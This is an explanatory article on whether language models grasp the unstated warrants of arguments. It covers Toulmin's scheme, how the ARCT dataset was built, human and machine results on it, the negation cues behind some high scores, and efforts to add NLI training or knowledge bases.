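# Can language models learn the commonsense warrants of arguments? What tests of machine argument comprehension show

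## Claims, reasons and the warrants between them

An argument is an attempt to support a statement, called the claim, by giving reasons for it, which older works on logic call premises. A reason is usually relevant to the claim only because of an unstated assumption, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the warrant in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). People fill in warrants so readily that they seldom notice doing it. Since 2018, researchers have built a series of tests of whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it too.

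*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) uses a small example adapted from earlier work: it is raining, therefore you should take an umbrella. The rain is the reason, the advice is the claim, and the warrant is that it is bad to get wet. If the warrant were instead that it is good to get wet, the same reason would support leaving the umbrella at home.

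### Toulmin's scheme

Toulmin pictured someone defending a claim against a challenger. Suppose the claim is that you should take an umbrella. The challenger first asks, "What have you got to go on?", and the arguer answers with the fact that it is raining. Toulmin called such facts data. A challenger who accepts the fact can still ask, "How do you get there?" More facts about the weather won't answer this question, so the arguer has to state the warrant, which is what entitles anyone to conclude from the rain that you should take an umbrella.

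*Introduction* (Hitchcock and Verheij, 2006), the opening chapter of a book of essays on the scheme, describes three further parts. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strongly the warrant supports the claim. A rebuttal names circumstances in which the warrant would not apply. In the umbrella example, these might be a gale or a walk of only two steps to a waiting car. Backing is what the arguer would cite if someone doubted the warrant itself, for example, that wet clothes are cold and take hours to dry.

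In Toulmin's stock example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject and the reason is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject, with the British Nationality Acts as backing. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, stresses that the warrant is a general rule, which allows the same inference about anyone else born there. By that standard, "it is bad to get wet" is a rather loose warrant. A strict one would be that when it is raining, you may infer that a person going out should carry an umbrella. The unpleasantness of getting wet would then be part of the backing. Niven and Kao use the word more broadly, for world knowledge that permits an inference, which is the useful sense for reading tests of language models.

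### The older idea of a missing premise

Long before Toulmin, logicians called an argument with a part left out an enthymeme. Hitchcock's *The Problem of Missing Premisses* traces the idea to Aristotle's remarks on public speaking. Aristotle wrote that to show that Doreius has won a contest with a crown for a prize, it is enough to say that Doreius has won at the Olympics. Everybody knows that the Olympics award crowns, so the hearer adds that part. But Aristotle defined an enthymeme as reasoning from likelihoods or signs, which was often short but did not have to be. The Stoics defined it as an incomplete syllogism, and the European tradition followed them.

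On this older view, the missing piece is an implicit premise, which the analyst has to restore so that the claim follows logically. This is harder than it looks. Adding "it is bad to get wet" does not make the umbrella argument valid, because you might be staying indoors. Adding "everyone should take an umbrella whenever it rains" would make it valid, but that premise is false. The analyst could instead add premises about going out, what umbrellas do and whether carrying one is worth the bother, but it isn't obvious where the list should stop.

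Some implicit premises are ordinary factual claims rather than warrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* includes a case from a New Hampshire newspaper, in which a Humane Society co-ordinator supported prison for an organiser of dog fights, arguing that the usual minor penalties would not be a sufficient deterrent. The co-ordinator left unsaid that penalties ought to deter and that prison would deter better. The first premise serves as a warrant because it makes the reason relevant to the choice of sentence. The second is a factual claim about the effect of prison.

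Most arguments have gaps. Hitchcock found that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of arguments sampled from scholarly books and 7.7% of those sampled from calls to radio talk shows.

### Why people leave warrants out

The usual explanation for unstated warrants is still Aristotle's: arguer and audience share the knowledge, so stating it would waste everyone's time. This explains why arguers leave a warrant out, but not how a hearer finds the right one among the thousands of things both parties know.

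Wilson and Sperber (2004) argue in *Relevance Theory* that hearers expect an utterance to be worth the effort of processing it. They consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that meets this expectation. Suppose Peter asks Mary whether John has paid back the money he owed her, and Mary replies, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." Peter wants to know why John hasn't paid, so he expects the reply to be an explanation. The first assumption that would make it one is that people who forget to go to the bank may be unable to repay what they owe, and Peter adopts this as an implicit premise. At the same time, he takes "bank" to mean the financial kind rather than the side of a river, because only that reading explains why John hasn't paid. Wilson and Sperber allow that he could still be wrong about what Mary meant, since the procedure yields the most plausible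 guess available to the hearer.

Hitchcock doubts that anything has been left out. People reasoning silently to themselves make the same jumps without any sense of skipping a step, and they have no audience for whom they might be shortening the argument. Hitchcock concludes that the warrant is a rule people reason by rather than a premise, much as a speaker follows grammar without reciting it. This seems a fair point about the psychology, but a reader who lacks the rule still will not follow the argument.

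Unstated warrants are a problem for machines that learn from text. Niven and Kao observe that the warrant of the umbrella argument would be hard to find in writing, because people mostly leave such things implicit. A model may still learn it indirectly, from many complaints about soaked shoes.

### Premise or warrant?

Toulmin's distinction between data and warrants has had critics from early on. In 1984 the argumentation theorists van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger objected that in practice nobody can reliably tell the two apart. They showed this by swapping the reason and the warrant in the Bermuda example. The arguer now says that a man born in Bermuda is a British subject when asked what she has to go on, and that Harry was born in Bermuda when asked how she gets from there to her claim.

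Hitchcock thought the example unrealistic, so he drew 50 real arguments at random from English-language scholarly books in a university library. In 49 of them, he easily separated the stated grounds from a general rule that would justify the step to the conclusion. This is decent evidence against the critics' claim that the two are "totally indistinguishable", but one expert with a stake in the answer did the sorting, and arguments in careful scholarly prose are probably easier to sort than most. In the volume Hitchcock edited with Verheij, the communication scholar James Klumpp reports that students have great difficulty with the same task.

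The philosopher James Freeman's work on how premises combine offers a way round the dispute. Some premises support a claim separately. Others are linked, meaning that each is relevant only in combination with the rest, as Hitchcock (2015) explains in *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage*. One of Freeman's examples is the argument that prices will rise because demand is increasing, and if demand increases, prices will rise. Neither premise gives a reason for the claim without the other. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) borrow this idea in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, treating the warrant as a premise that is linked to the stated reason and supports the claim together with it. "It is raining" and "it is bad to get wet" fit the pattern well enough.

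Freeman's own position is less accommodating than this use of it suggests, since *Toulmin's Problematic Notion of Warrant* (Freeman, 2011) argues that warrants are not parts of arguments at all and that analysts are wrong to label a sentence in a text as one. A general statement that an arguer writes down for a challenger is better read as a premise. The difference between the two views matters little for testing, because a warrant printed as a possible answer is a sentence like any other, and the test-taker has to judge whether it connects with the reason.

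An argument can have more than one possible warrant, which matters for testing. Hitchcock's counterexample to the assumption of a single missing premise is the familiar argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule behind it could be that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal, that anything no more dangerous than some legal thing should be, or a still broader rule about treating equal risks equally. Each would justify the step, and the wording doesn't show which one the arguer had in mind. When the arguer is absent, Hitchcock advises asking "How might you get there?" instead of "How do you get there?" An examiner who wants a single correct answer therefore has to exclude the other warrants by some other means, for instance by offering only two options.

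### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Grasping the warrant of an argument can mean several things, and a person or a program may do one of them without the others.

The most basic requirement is background knowledge. A reader of the umbrella argument needs to know that rain makes people wet, that umbrellas keep it off and that most people would rather stay dry. A reader can know all of this without connecting it to the argument. Readers also still need background knowledge when they are given the warrant. Niven and Kao give the example of an argument that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. Even when shown the candidate warrants, a solver has to know that Google is a search engine and how consumer choice relates to monopoly.

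Identifying the warrant an arguer relied on takes interpretation. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), a set of 1,970 items that Habernal and colleagues published in 2018, tests this with two candidate warrants for each argument. In one item, the claim is that marijuana isn't a gateway drug (a drug whose use leads to more dangerous ones), and the reason is that milk isn't one either, even though most people drink it as children. The candidates are "milk is similar to marijuana" and "milk is not marijuana". The first is correct because the argument can't work without it. It is also a false analogy, as Habernal and colleagues point out, while the second is plainly true, so a solver that chose the truer sentence would fail the item.

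Hitchcock adds, following the philosopher Robert Ennis, that the assumption an argument needs may differ from the one its author used. Someone who recommends an umbrella may be thinking only of your new suit, but the argument can work with a weaker assumption or an entirely different one.

Writing a warrant unaided is harder than choosing between two, because the writer has to search through many possible warrants. Written warrants are also harder to mark. Habernal and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Boltužić and Šnajder asked people to write the propositions connecting premises to claims, and the answers varied heavily in depth and content. Hitchcock's discussion of marijuana and alcohol gives reason to expect some of that variation even from people who understood the arguments perfectly.

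Another skill is judging whether the warrant is true and strong enough to support the claim. Hitchcock discusses a jealous husband who concludes that his wife is having an affair because he saw her walking to the bus stop with a man from her office. The warrant, that a married woman who walks to the bus stop with a male colleague is having an affair with him, is easy to state and clearly bad once stated. A system that could state it and still accept the husband's conclusion would be able to reconstruct warrants but not evaluate them, and for most practical uses of argument evaluation would matter more.

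### Some terms from machine learning

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the program predicts text well. Most current models learn to predict the next word or fragment of a word, while BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to fill in words that its trainers had blanked out. Chatbots are then trained further to follow instructions. The prediction stage does not single out warrants, so anything a model learns about them there, it learns because they help it predict what people write.

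Fine-tuning trains a language model further on examples of one task, such as a few thousand arguments with the correct warrant marked. In zero-shot testing, the model gets only the question, with no training on the task and no worked examples in the prompt. The difference affects how to interpret results, because a model fine-tuned on one dataset can also learn patterns peculiar to that dataset.

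Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. "It is raining heavily" entails "it is raining", contradicts "it is dry outside" and is neutral towards "you should take an umbrella", because that advice doesn't follow from the words alone. A system could therefore be very good at NLI without being able to explain why people want umbrellas in the rain.

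Chance level is the average score from blind guessing, which is 50% on a test with two options per question. On such a test with 400 questions, a guesser would score between about 45% and 55% roughly nineteen times in twenty, so a score of 53% is no evidence of ability. A score of 70% shows that the solver has found something in the questions that correlates with the right answer, which could be the link between reason and claim or an accident of wording.

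## How the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task was built

Each ARCT item has two candidate warrants, one right and one wrong. The wrong one needs more care to write, because a solver can reject a silly or irrelevant sentence without looking at the argument. People also give widely varying answers when asked directly what an argument assumes. Habernal and colleagues avoided both problems by having people write the wrong warrant first.

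### Starting from the opposite claim

One commenter in Habernal and colleagues' data argues that declawing cats should be illegal because cats "need to use their claws for defense and instinct". The warrant is hard to state without repeating the reason. The researchers suggest it could be "if cat needs claws for instincts, declawing would be against nature", but this sounds superfluous because the reason already leads obviously to the claim.

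The method begins by reversing the claim. Suppose someone says it should be legal to declaw your cat, but keeps the reason that cats need their claws for defence and instinct. This sounds absurd until you add the alternative warrant, that most house cats don't face enemies. If claws are mainly for fighting, a house cat with no enemies loses little without them.

The second step is to change the alternative warrant as little as possible so that it supports the original claim. The result, "most house cats face enemies", is a plausible warrant for the original argument, and few people would have come up with it directly.

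Write R for the reason, C for the claim, ¬C for the opposite claim, W for the warrant and AW for the alternative warrant. Every item should then satisfy two conditions:

- R and W together support C.
- R and AW together support ¬C.

"Support" here is weaker than logical entailment, because Habernal and colleagues think most everyday arguments allow exceptions and formal logic describes them poorly.

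If the conditions hold, someone who sees only the two sentences about cats and their enemies has no grounds for choosing between them. Seeing the reason as well doesn't help, since it fits both. The solver has to work out which sentence leads from the reason to this particular claim, which is roughly what grasping a warrant means. But the correct option is always an edited copy of the wrong one, and editing can leave traces unrelated to the argument.

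The method also reveals weak points in an argument. Once the warrant about enemies is stated, an opponent can question whether house cats have any, which the original comment gave no reason to do.

The warrant depends on which alternative somebody happened to think of. The sentence about nature and the sentence about enemies both connect the reason with the claim, but only the opposite of the second makes a decent case for legal declawing. The method therefore favours assumptions that are easy to deny, and for some arguments it produces no warrant. Habernal and colleagues found that when the arguer's position is built deeply into a reason, attempts to reverse it produce nonsense or something closer to what Toulmin called a rebuttal. ARCT leaves such arguments out, so its scores don't measure how well a model understands them.

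### From 5,000 comments to 1,970 items

The arguments came from Room for Debate, a section of the *New York Times* website where readers commented on topical questions. Habernal and colleagues preferred it to dedicated debate sites, which they found full of classroom assignments, silly topics and bad writing. They picked 188 debates with a yes-or-no question in the title and wrote two opposing claims for each. They then drew 5,000 comments at random from about 11,000 highly ranked ones. Between December 2016 and April 2017, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, processed these comments in eight steps. The project cost about $6,000, including bonuses and trial runs.

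In the first step, workers decided which of the two claims each comment supported, if either. They found 2,884 comments that sincerely took a side. According to the notes that Habernal and colleagues published with the data, another 481 took a side sarcastically, 303 presented both sides, 1,083 had no stance, and the workers' answers were too uncertain to use for 249.

In the second step, workers marked the passages that gave reasons for the commenter's claim. The researchers dropped 856 comments, mostly because the workers' markings left the status of at least one segment unclear. The remaining 2,026 comments contained 5,119 reason passages.

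In the third step, workers rewrote each passage as a short plain sentence, called a gist, or rejected it as not really a reason. One commenter, who believed 3-D printing would change the world, had written that "economic growth requires innovation, enabled through this kind of technologies". Workers shortened this to "Economic growth needs innovation." The step produced 4,294 gists.

In the fourth step, workers saw each gist without its comment, alongside both claims, and judged which claim it made more plausible. Of the 4,235 gists they judged, 1,955 pointed to the commenter's own claim, 996 could go either way, 605 rephrased the claim and 679, or about one in six, pointed to the opposite claim.

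Habernal and colleagues kept only the 1,955 gists that pointed to the commenter's stance. They excluded 996 reasons that could go either way, reporting that these were mostly rather irrelevant in practice, which is a fair ground for dropping them. But the choice affects what the test measures, because reasons that could go either way depend heavily on their warrants, while a reader could usually guess the direction of the remaining arguments without seeing a warrant.

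In step 5, workers wrote alternative warrants, explaining why the reason supported the opposite claim, or declared this impossible. Habernal and colleagues call it the trickiest step, requiring creativity and some "brain twisting". They collected four attempts per reason, which yielded 5,342 alternative warrants. For the reason about economic growth, one worker wrote "there is no innovation in 3-d printing since it's unsustainable", and another wrote "it can be done by more than just 3d printing".

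In step 6, other workers checked the alternative warrants. They saw an alternative warrant with the opposite claim and had to pick the real reason from a pair. They succeeded for 3,791 alternative warrants. The difficulty of this check depends on how the false reason was chosen, and the published accounts disagree about that. Habernal and colleagues describe it in the main paper as the least similar reason from the same debate. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) describe it as the most similar in *SemEval-2018 Task 12*, a report on a competition that used the data. If the false reason was very dissimilar, a worker could often have passed by matching words.

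The same workers rated how logical each explanation was, from 0 to 2. After looking through the scores, the researchers set a lenient cut-off, an average of 0.68, well below the middle of the scale. This removed roughly the weakest 30% and left 2,613. The sentence about unsustainable 3-D printing scored 1.88. "Industry can't change the world" also passed, with 0.84. It was an alternative warrant for the reason that 3-D printing has the power to change all industries. It does lead from that reason to the claim that 3-D printing won't change the world, but it is an odd thing to believe.

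In step 7, workers wrote the warrant itself by making the smallest change that would turn each alternative warrant into a warrant for the original claim. They succeeded in 2,447 cases. The two examples became "there is much innovation in 3-d printing and it is sustainable" and "industry can change the world". Workers often only had to add or remove a negation, as in the second example.

In step 8, the final check, workers checked each complete item to make sure that only one of its two warrants fitted, and an expert settled disputed cases. This left 1,970 items.

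The items are not all independent of one another. By the end of step 7, the comment about 3-D printing had yielded six pairs of warrants, three of them for the same reason, about economic growth. A solver who misunderstands a reason like this may therefore get several items wrong.

To measure agreement, the researchers gave a sample of the material to 18 workers, split into two groups of nine. A statistical program estimated each group's most likely answers, giving more weight to workers who seemed reliable. The researchers then compared the two groups as if they were two experts, using kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 for stance and 0.42 for the direction of a reason, and a related measure gave 0.51 for marking the reasons. These scores are middling, and the lowest was for the step that decided which reasons went forward.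 The final check, which relied on qualified workers and on experts for hard cases, has no agreement score. Such a score would have shown how often careful readers accepted the official answer.

Finally, they divided the items by the year of the debate. The 1,210 items from 2011 to 2015 became the training set, which a program can learn from. The 316 items from 2016 became the development set, for choosing between versions of a program, and the 444 from 2017 became the test set. Splitting by year removes much of the overlap in topics and vocabulary, so a program gains less from remembering what people said about a subject.

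### When the correct warrant is a bad one

Habernal and colleagues suggest reading an item as a single argument, with the reason first, then "and since" and one of the warrants, then the claim. The milk item from the previous section then runs roughly like this: most people drink milk in childhood and it doesn't lead them to drugs, and since milk is similar to marijuana, marijuana isn't a gateway drug either. The argument is terrible, but its reason bears on its claim, which it wouldn't if the warrant were "milk is not marijuana". So "milk is similar to marijuana" is the right answer even though it is false.

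The item also falls short of the design, in which the alternative warrant should make the reason support the opposite claim, that marijuana is a gateway drug. Saying that milk is not marijuana only undermines the comparison, and leaves open whether marijuana is a gateway drug. The item still works as a choice between two options, because one warrant connects the reason to the claim and the other doesn't, but it would work much less well if the claim were reversed.

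Other items depend on values. In one, the reason is that Miss America gives scholarships and the claim is that Miss America is good for women. The warrant is "scholarships would give women a chance to study" and the alternative is "scholarships would take women from the home". A reader who thinks a life outside the home is good for women could accept either. The alternative is wrong only if leaving the home is bad for women, and the solver has to recognise that the sentence is meant to imply this, whether or not they agree.

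So a high score on ARCT would show that a solver can tell which sentence an argument needs, but not that it can tell a sound argument from a foolish one. Habernal and colleagues did not check the quality of the comments they collected, and the ratings in step 6 covered only the alternative warrants. They don't report how many of the 1,970 correct warrants are false, so it's unclear how often a solver would be wrong if it always chose the sentence more likely to be true.

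### How people did

To find out how hard the task is for people, Habernal and colleagues gave 173 Mechanical Turk participants ten questions each, drawn from a random sample of 100 test set questions. The average score was 79.8%, and thirty participants answered all ten correctly. Participants who reported extensive formal training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%, while general education made almost no difference.

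Ten questions give only a rough measure of one person's ability. If all 173 participants had had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, about 19 of them would have got full marks by luck, so the 30 perfect scores are weaker evidence of exceptional ability than they appear. The averages are more reliable because they rest on 1,730 answers, but some questions were harder than others, and the researchers could not control for who received which. The study also doesn't show that training in logic caused the higher scores. People who seek out such training may already be more careful readers, or may take a paid quiz more seriously.

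The researchers label these results "human upper bounds", which is misleading for an average. It is also unclear why people missed a fifth of the questions. Some presumably rushed, and others may have had sensible objections to the official answer, as with the scholarships. A program that scored 95% would have outperformed hasty readers if rushing caused the errors, but if sensible objections did, it might partly have learned the preferences of the people who wrote the items.

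Participants also rated their familiarity with the topic of each question on a three-point scale. The researchers grouped participants by education and training, and in almost all groups they found no significant correlation between familiarity and score. They conclude that the skill is probably independent of topic-specific knowledge. This is plausible because each item comes with the debate's title and a short description, so a reader can see how enemies are relevant to claws without having followed the declawing controversy.

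A real correlation may have failed to reach significance, though, because the researchers divided 173 people into small groups and each person answered only ten questions. The participants also rated their own knowledge, which people often misjudge.

More importantly, the study compared people who shared a great deal of ordinary knowledge. Even a participant who had never thought about declawing knew what a cat was, that animals fight with their claws and that house cats live mostly indoors. The study therefore can't show that solving the items takes no knowledge of the world, and Niven and Kao's example of Google and monopoly suggests that it takes quite a lot. A program trained on 1,210 items in 2018 might not have had any of that knowledge.

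### The first programs

Habernal and colleagues built four versions of an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. The basic design summarised the reason and the claim, then used the result to weight the words of each warrant, a technique known as attention. A more elaborate design, called intra-warrant attention, built a separate attention signal for each warrant. The researchers ran both designs with and without the debate's title and description, and trained each version three times from different random starting points.

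| Solver | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| N-gram model, choosing the less probable warrant | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Attention | 48.8% | 51.3% |
| Attention, with title and description | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| Intra-warrant attention | 63.8% | 55.6% |
| Intra-warrant attention, with title and description | 63.7% | 56.0% |
| People, all participants | not tested | 79.8% |
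| People with extensive training in reasoning | not tested | 90.9% |

The best network scored 56.0% on the test set, nearly 24 points below the average participant. Even its lead over guessing was uncertain, because its scores had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across the three runs. The researchers read 50 of its mistakes on the development set and found no pattern.

Programs have since improved a good deal on this result. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, ran an off-the-shelf NLI model on the same 444 test items, with no training on ARCT. They joined the reason to each warrant and chose the pair that the model rated as more clearly entailing the claim. This method picked the correct warrant 70.05% of the time. The model could not have learned patterns of wording from ARCT's training set, though it may have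 learned some from its own training data.

Each item in the task contains a second training example, because the reason and the alternative warrant are designed to make a good argument for the opposite claim. In a 2018 experiment, Habernal and colleagues added these examples, doubling the training set. They expected the networks to benefit, but the networks did no better than guessing. The researchers thought this was because the opposing claims differed only slightly, usually by a negation, and the networks couldn't pick this up. Each warrant also now appeared once as the right answer and once as the wrong one, so the networks could no longer use words in the warrants alone to predict the answer, if they had been doing so before.

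The n-gram model in the table gives more direct evidence that the wording of the options hinted at the answer. It estimates how probable a sentence is from how often each word follows the three before it in 500 million words of web text. Habernal and colleagues applied it to the two warrants alone, without the reason or the claim, so it should have scored 50% on a perfectly balanced test.

They then chose the warrant that the model rated as *less* probable, because a worker had made each correct warrant by altering somebody else's sentence, and an altered sentence tends to be slightly less fluent than one written from scratch. Length may also have contributed. A longer sentence usually gets a lower probability because there are more word probabilities to multiply, and the researchers mention no correction for this. Without one, an added "not" would be enough to make a warrant look less probable.

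On the development set, the rule picked the correct warrant 61.7% of the time, about two points below the best neural network. Blind guessing on 316 items would score between about 44% and 56% in 95% of cases, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. On the test set, the same rule scored 50.0%. The n-gram model had learned nothing from ARCT's training items, so memorising them can't explain the drop. The two sets must differ in how their options are worded, perhaps because they came from different debates or different workers.

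Habernal and colleagues concluded from the failed training with opposite claims that looking at words and phrases is not enough to solve the task. The n-gram model's score of 50.0% on the test set shows only that one crude measure of fluency was useless there. A program more sensitive to wording might still find other cues, as BERT did the following year.

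## The 2018 shared task and attempts to add outside knowledge

Habernal and colleagues also opened ARCT to other researchers as Task 12 of SemEval-2018, one of an annual series of competitions for programs that process language. Twenty-one systems took part. The winner picked the correct warrant for 71.2% of the 444 test items, and no other system scored above 60.6%.

In a forum post for entrants, *Using external knowledge*, Ivan Habernal (2018), one of the organisers, wrote that the 1,210 training items were probably too few to train a network from scratch. Entrants could use anything else, including databases of facts and networks trained on other tasks, as long as they did not train on the test items. In another post, *Test phase and organizational info*, Habernal wrote that teams would have three weeks in January for the test phase, that their scores would be hidden until afterwards,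 and that only their last upload would count.

Most teams built neural networks, often LSTMs with attention like the organisers' own model. Habernal and colleagues report scores of 60.6%, 60.4% and 59.0% for second, third and fourth place. One team combined 623 networks and scored 53.4%, less than a point above the organisers' random baseline of 52.7%. Four systems scored below that baseline.

Only the top three systems beat random guessing by the organisers' significance test. The test was too strict on the rest, because it compared them with a single set of random guesses that happened to score well. Fifteen systems scored 55% or more, which random guessing seldom achieves on 444 items, so most of them had probably learned something, though not necessarily about arguments.

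### Easy and hard items

All 21 systems got the same 32 items right, and all of them got another 13 wrong. For each of about 90 items, fewer than five systems chose the right answer. If the systems had guessed independently, you would expect no items in the first two groups and about two in the third, so they must have relied on something in common.

When the organisers read the easy items, they found a negation in the correct warrants. In one item, the claim is that Turkey doesn't belong in NATO, and the reason is that it has little in common with the other NATO countries. The correct warrant is "diversity wouldn't be good for NATO" and the alternative is "diversity would be good for NATO", so a program that always chose the negative sentence would get it right. In the hard items, the same rule gives the wrong answer. In one of these, the claim is that Christians have created a harmful atmosphere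 for gays, and the reason is that the Bible is inconsistent about sex and marriage. The correct warrant is that many Christians take the Bible literally, and the alternative is that many do not.

The pattern arose because workers often made the items by adding "not" to an alternative warrant. Habernal and colleagues suggested pairing every test item with a copy that had the opposite claim and the warrants switched, so that favouring "not" would no longer help. Niven and Kao did this the following year, after tracing BERT's higher score to similar cues.

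### Training on inference first

The organisers also suspected that outside knowledge might be key to the task, because the strongest systems had first trained on natural language inference (NLI). In *GIST at SemEval-2018 Task 12*, Choi and Lee (2018) describe the winning system. They trained ESIM, a network that compares two sentences word by word, on SNLI and MultiNLI, two collections of about half a million NLI sentence pairs each. They then froze the network so that training on ARCT could not overwrite what it had learned.

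The frozen network compared each candidate warrant with the claim, with the reason and with the other warrant. A small new LSTM processed the same sentences so that the system could learn something specific to ARCT. The final layers combined both networks' outputs into one score per warrant, and the system chose the warrant with the higher score.

GIST averaged 71.1% accuracy over ten runs. When Choi and Lee trained the same design on ARCT alone, it averaged 59.9%, about the same as the runners-up. Removing the comparison between the two warrants lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with NLI training but did not lower it without that training, presumably because a network has to learn how to compare sentences before a comparison helps.

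The cause of the 11-point gain is less clear. Choi and Lee suggest that a machine can pick up common sense from a large, similar task, and NLI pairs do draw on everyday knowledge. *Filling the Gap* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025) reprints an SNLI pair in which one sentence describes a woman with "a very big grin" and the other says she has been shot. The sentences conflict because people with gunshot wounds seldom grin. But NLI training also teaches a network how a small change such as adding "not" affects a sentence's meaning, and ARCT's warrants often differ by such a change. Choi and Lee did not report scores with the claim or the reason removed, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. In 2026, Feng and Bikakis got 70.05% from an NLI model with no ARCT training, which shows that skill at NLI can be enough for a score like GIST's.

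The fourth-placed system transferred less from NLI and gained less from it. Niven and Kao (2018), in *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12*, transferred only an encoder, the part of a network that turns a single sentence into a list of numbers. They trained the layers that matched warrants to arguments from scratch. Their entry scored 59.0%. After the competition, they used the development set to find better settings, and the system then averaged 64.43% on the test set, compared with 61.81% when the encoder also started from random numbers.

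Each of these averages covers 200 runs. A network's starting numbers are partly random, and with only 1,210 training items, runs that start differently can end up making quite different choices. The two averages differ by about 12 test items, a gap that chance can easily produce in a single run, as the uneven scores of the organisers' own best network had shown. Averaging over 200 runs nearly cancels out this variation, but it doesn't remove the effect of chance in the choice of test questions, because every run answers the same 444.

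The result also depends on the size of the encoder. Niven and Kao tried five sizes and found a clear gain from transfer at only one. At the other four, transfer changed the average by a third of a point or less, usually for the worse. The best average without transfer was 63.10%, from the smallest encoder, so the advantage of transfer was arguably 1.3 points rather than 2.6.

Niven and Kao then withheld the claim. ARCT was designed to be impossible without it, but the network still averaged 60.60%. This is partly because some reasons reveal the claim. In one example, a commenter who says that comments add a lot to an article and are something to look forward to clearly doesn't think that comment sections have failed. The correct warrant calls comments "a welcome distraction from my work", while the alternative says they "always distract me". A program can match the positive reason to the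 positive warrant without understanding what the argument is about. Niven and Kao suspected that their network was doing something like this.

### What the Google item takes for granted

The item that Niven and Kao use to show how much a solver has to know argues that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the alternative is that all of them do. Spelled out, the background knowledge it takes to choose between them comes to at least this much:

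- Google runs a search engine, and other search engines exist.
- A site that redirects to Google sends its visitors there automatically, whether or not they wanted to go.
- A choice between several options is worth little if they all lead to the same place.
- A monopoly has no serious competitors, and it can do harm because its customers have nowhere else to go.
- A company has less power over customers who can leave.

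The solver also has to put these facts together. If every rival redirects to Google, people who try to avoid Google end up there anyway, so the choice mentioned in the reason isn't real and the argument fails. The background note that comes with the item doesn't help, because it reports a complaint by European regulators that Google's Android phones block rival services, which if anything supports the opposite claim.

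The test set contains the same reason and claim with another pair of warrants, and all 21 systems in the competition got that version wrong. Its correct warrant is that people "can opt-out from being indexed by their search engine", and the alternative is that they cannot. The systems may have failed simply because the negation is in the incorrect warrant. But answering correctly also requires new facts and a line of reasoning that many human readers might find difficult. Indexing means adding a website's pages to the list that a search engine searches, so the people opting out must be website owners, and "use" in the reason has to include having your site listed.

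*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* did not require complete warrants, and *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes that freely written warrants like these may rest on further unstated assumptions. Annotators for the 2026 resource must keep adding premises until the conclusion follows logically. For the Google item, they would have to write out most of the list above.

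### Looking the facts up

Botschen, Sorokin and Gurevych (2018) say in *Frame- and Entity-Based Knowledge for Common-Sense Argumentative Reasoning* that none of the competing systems had concentrated on adding world knowledge. They tried this by connecting the organisers' best network to two reference works.

FrameNet is a hand-built dictionary of about a thousand typical situations, called frames, and the words that evoke them. The verb "buy" can evoke a frame for commercial purchases or, when someone buys a lie, a frame for being deceived. Wikidata is a volunteer-maintained database with entries for more than 40 million people, places, companies, concepts and other entities. It stores facts as links between entries, for example that Honolulu is the capital of Hawaii.

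Botschen and colleagues used one program to tag the frames in each sentence of an ARCT item and another to match words and phrases to Wikidata entries. A third program had computed a list of numbers for each frame and entry from its links to other entries. The researchers attached these numbers to the ones that already represented each word, and the LSTM processed the longer lists. The network therefore received numbers based on Google's links to other entries, rather than a statement such as "Google is a search engine", and had to learn from the training items how to use those numbers.

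The table sets their results beside those of the two systems that used NLI. All figures are average scores on the ARCT test set.

| System | What the researchers added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Lee | NLI-trained comparison network | 59.9% | 71.1% |
| Niven and Kao | NLI-trained sentence encoder | 61.8% | 64.4% |
| Botschen and colleagues | Wikidata entries | 55.7% | 56.8% |
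| Botschen and colleagues | FrameNet frames | 55.7% | 56.8% |
| Botschen and colleagues | Both | 55.7% | 55.9% |

A gain of 1.1 points is about five test items. Botschen and colleagues ran each version ten times, and scores varied by around two points between runs, so chance could easily have produced the whole gain.

The lookups often failed. The program found only 0.7 Wikidata entries per sentence on average. Botschen and colleagues checked a sample of 50 test items by hand and found that the network had no entry in 44% of its errors, at least partly wrong entries in 52%, and correct entries in only 4%. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether correct facts would have helped.

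Botschen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the task needs logical analysis more than facts. In one of their examples, the claim is that companies can't be trusted, and the reason is that corporations have only one goal, to make a profit. The correct warrant is that they do not have to satisfy customers to make a profit, and the alternative is that they do. Both warrants mention the same things, so looking those things up cannot distinguish them.

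They were right about these lookups, but a logical analysis would need facts too. To get from profit to distrust, it would need a premise such as "a company that doesn't need to please its customers has little reason to be honest with them". Neither database is built to store such generalisations. For the Google item, Wikidata could supply the first fact on the list, and FrameNet might identify that somebody is making a choice, but the network would still have nothing to connect redirects with choice, or choice with monopoly power.

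### Wikipedia and generated knowledge

Later work looked for sources with richer connections, mostly for the related task of telling whether one statement supports or attacks another. *Uncovering Implicit Inferences for Improved Relational Argument Mining* (Saadat-Yazdi, Pan and Kökciyan, 2023) replaced the fixed database with COMET, a language model trained on everyday causes and effects. The researchers used COMET to generate consequences of each statement, then looked for chains that joined the two. On two of three datasets, this beat the best earlier methods by 2 to 5% in F1, a measure that combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct. But the chains could join almost any two statements, and in one error the only link was the word "good".

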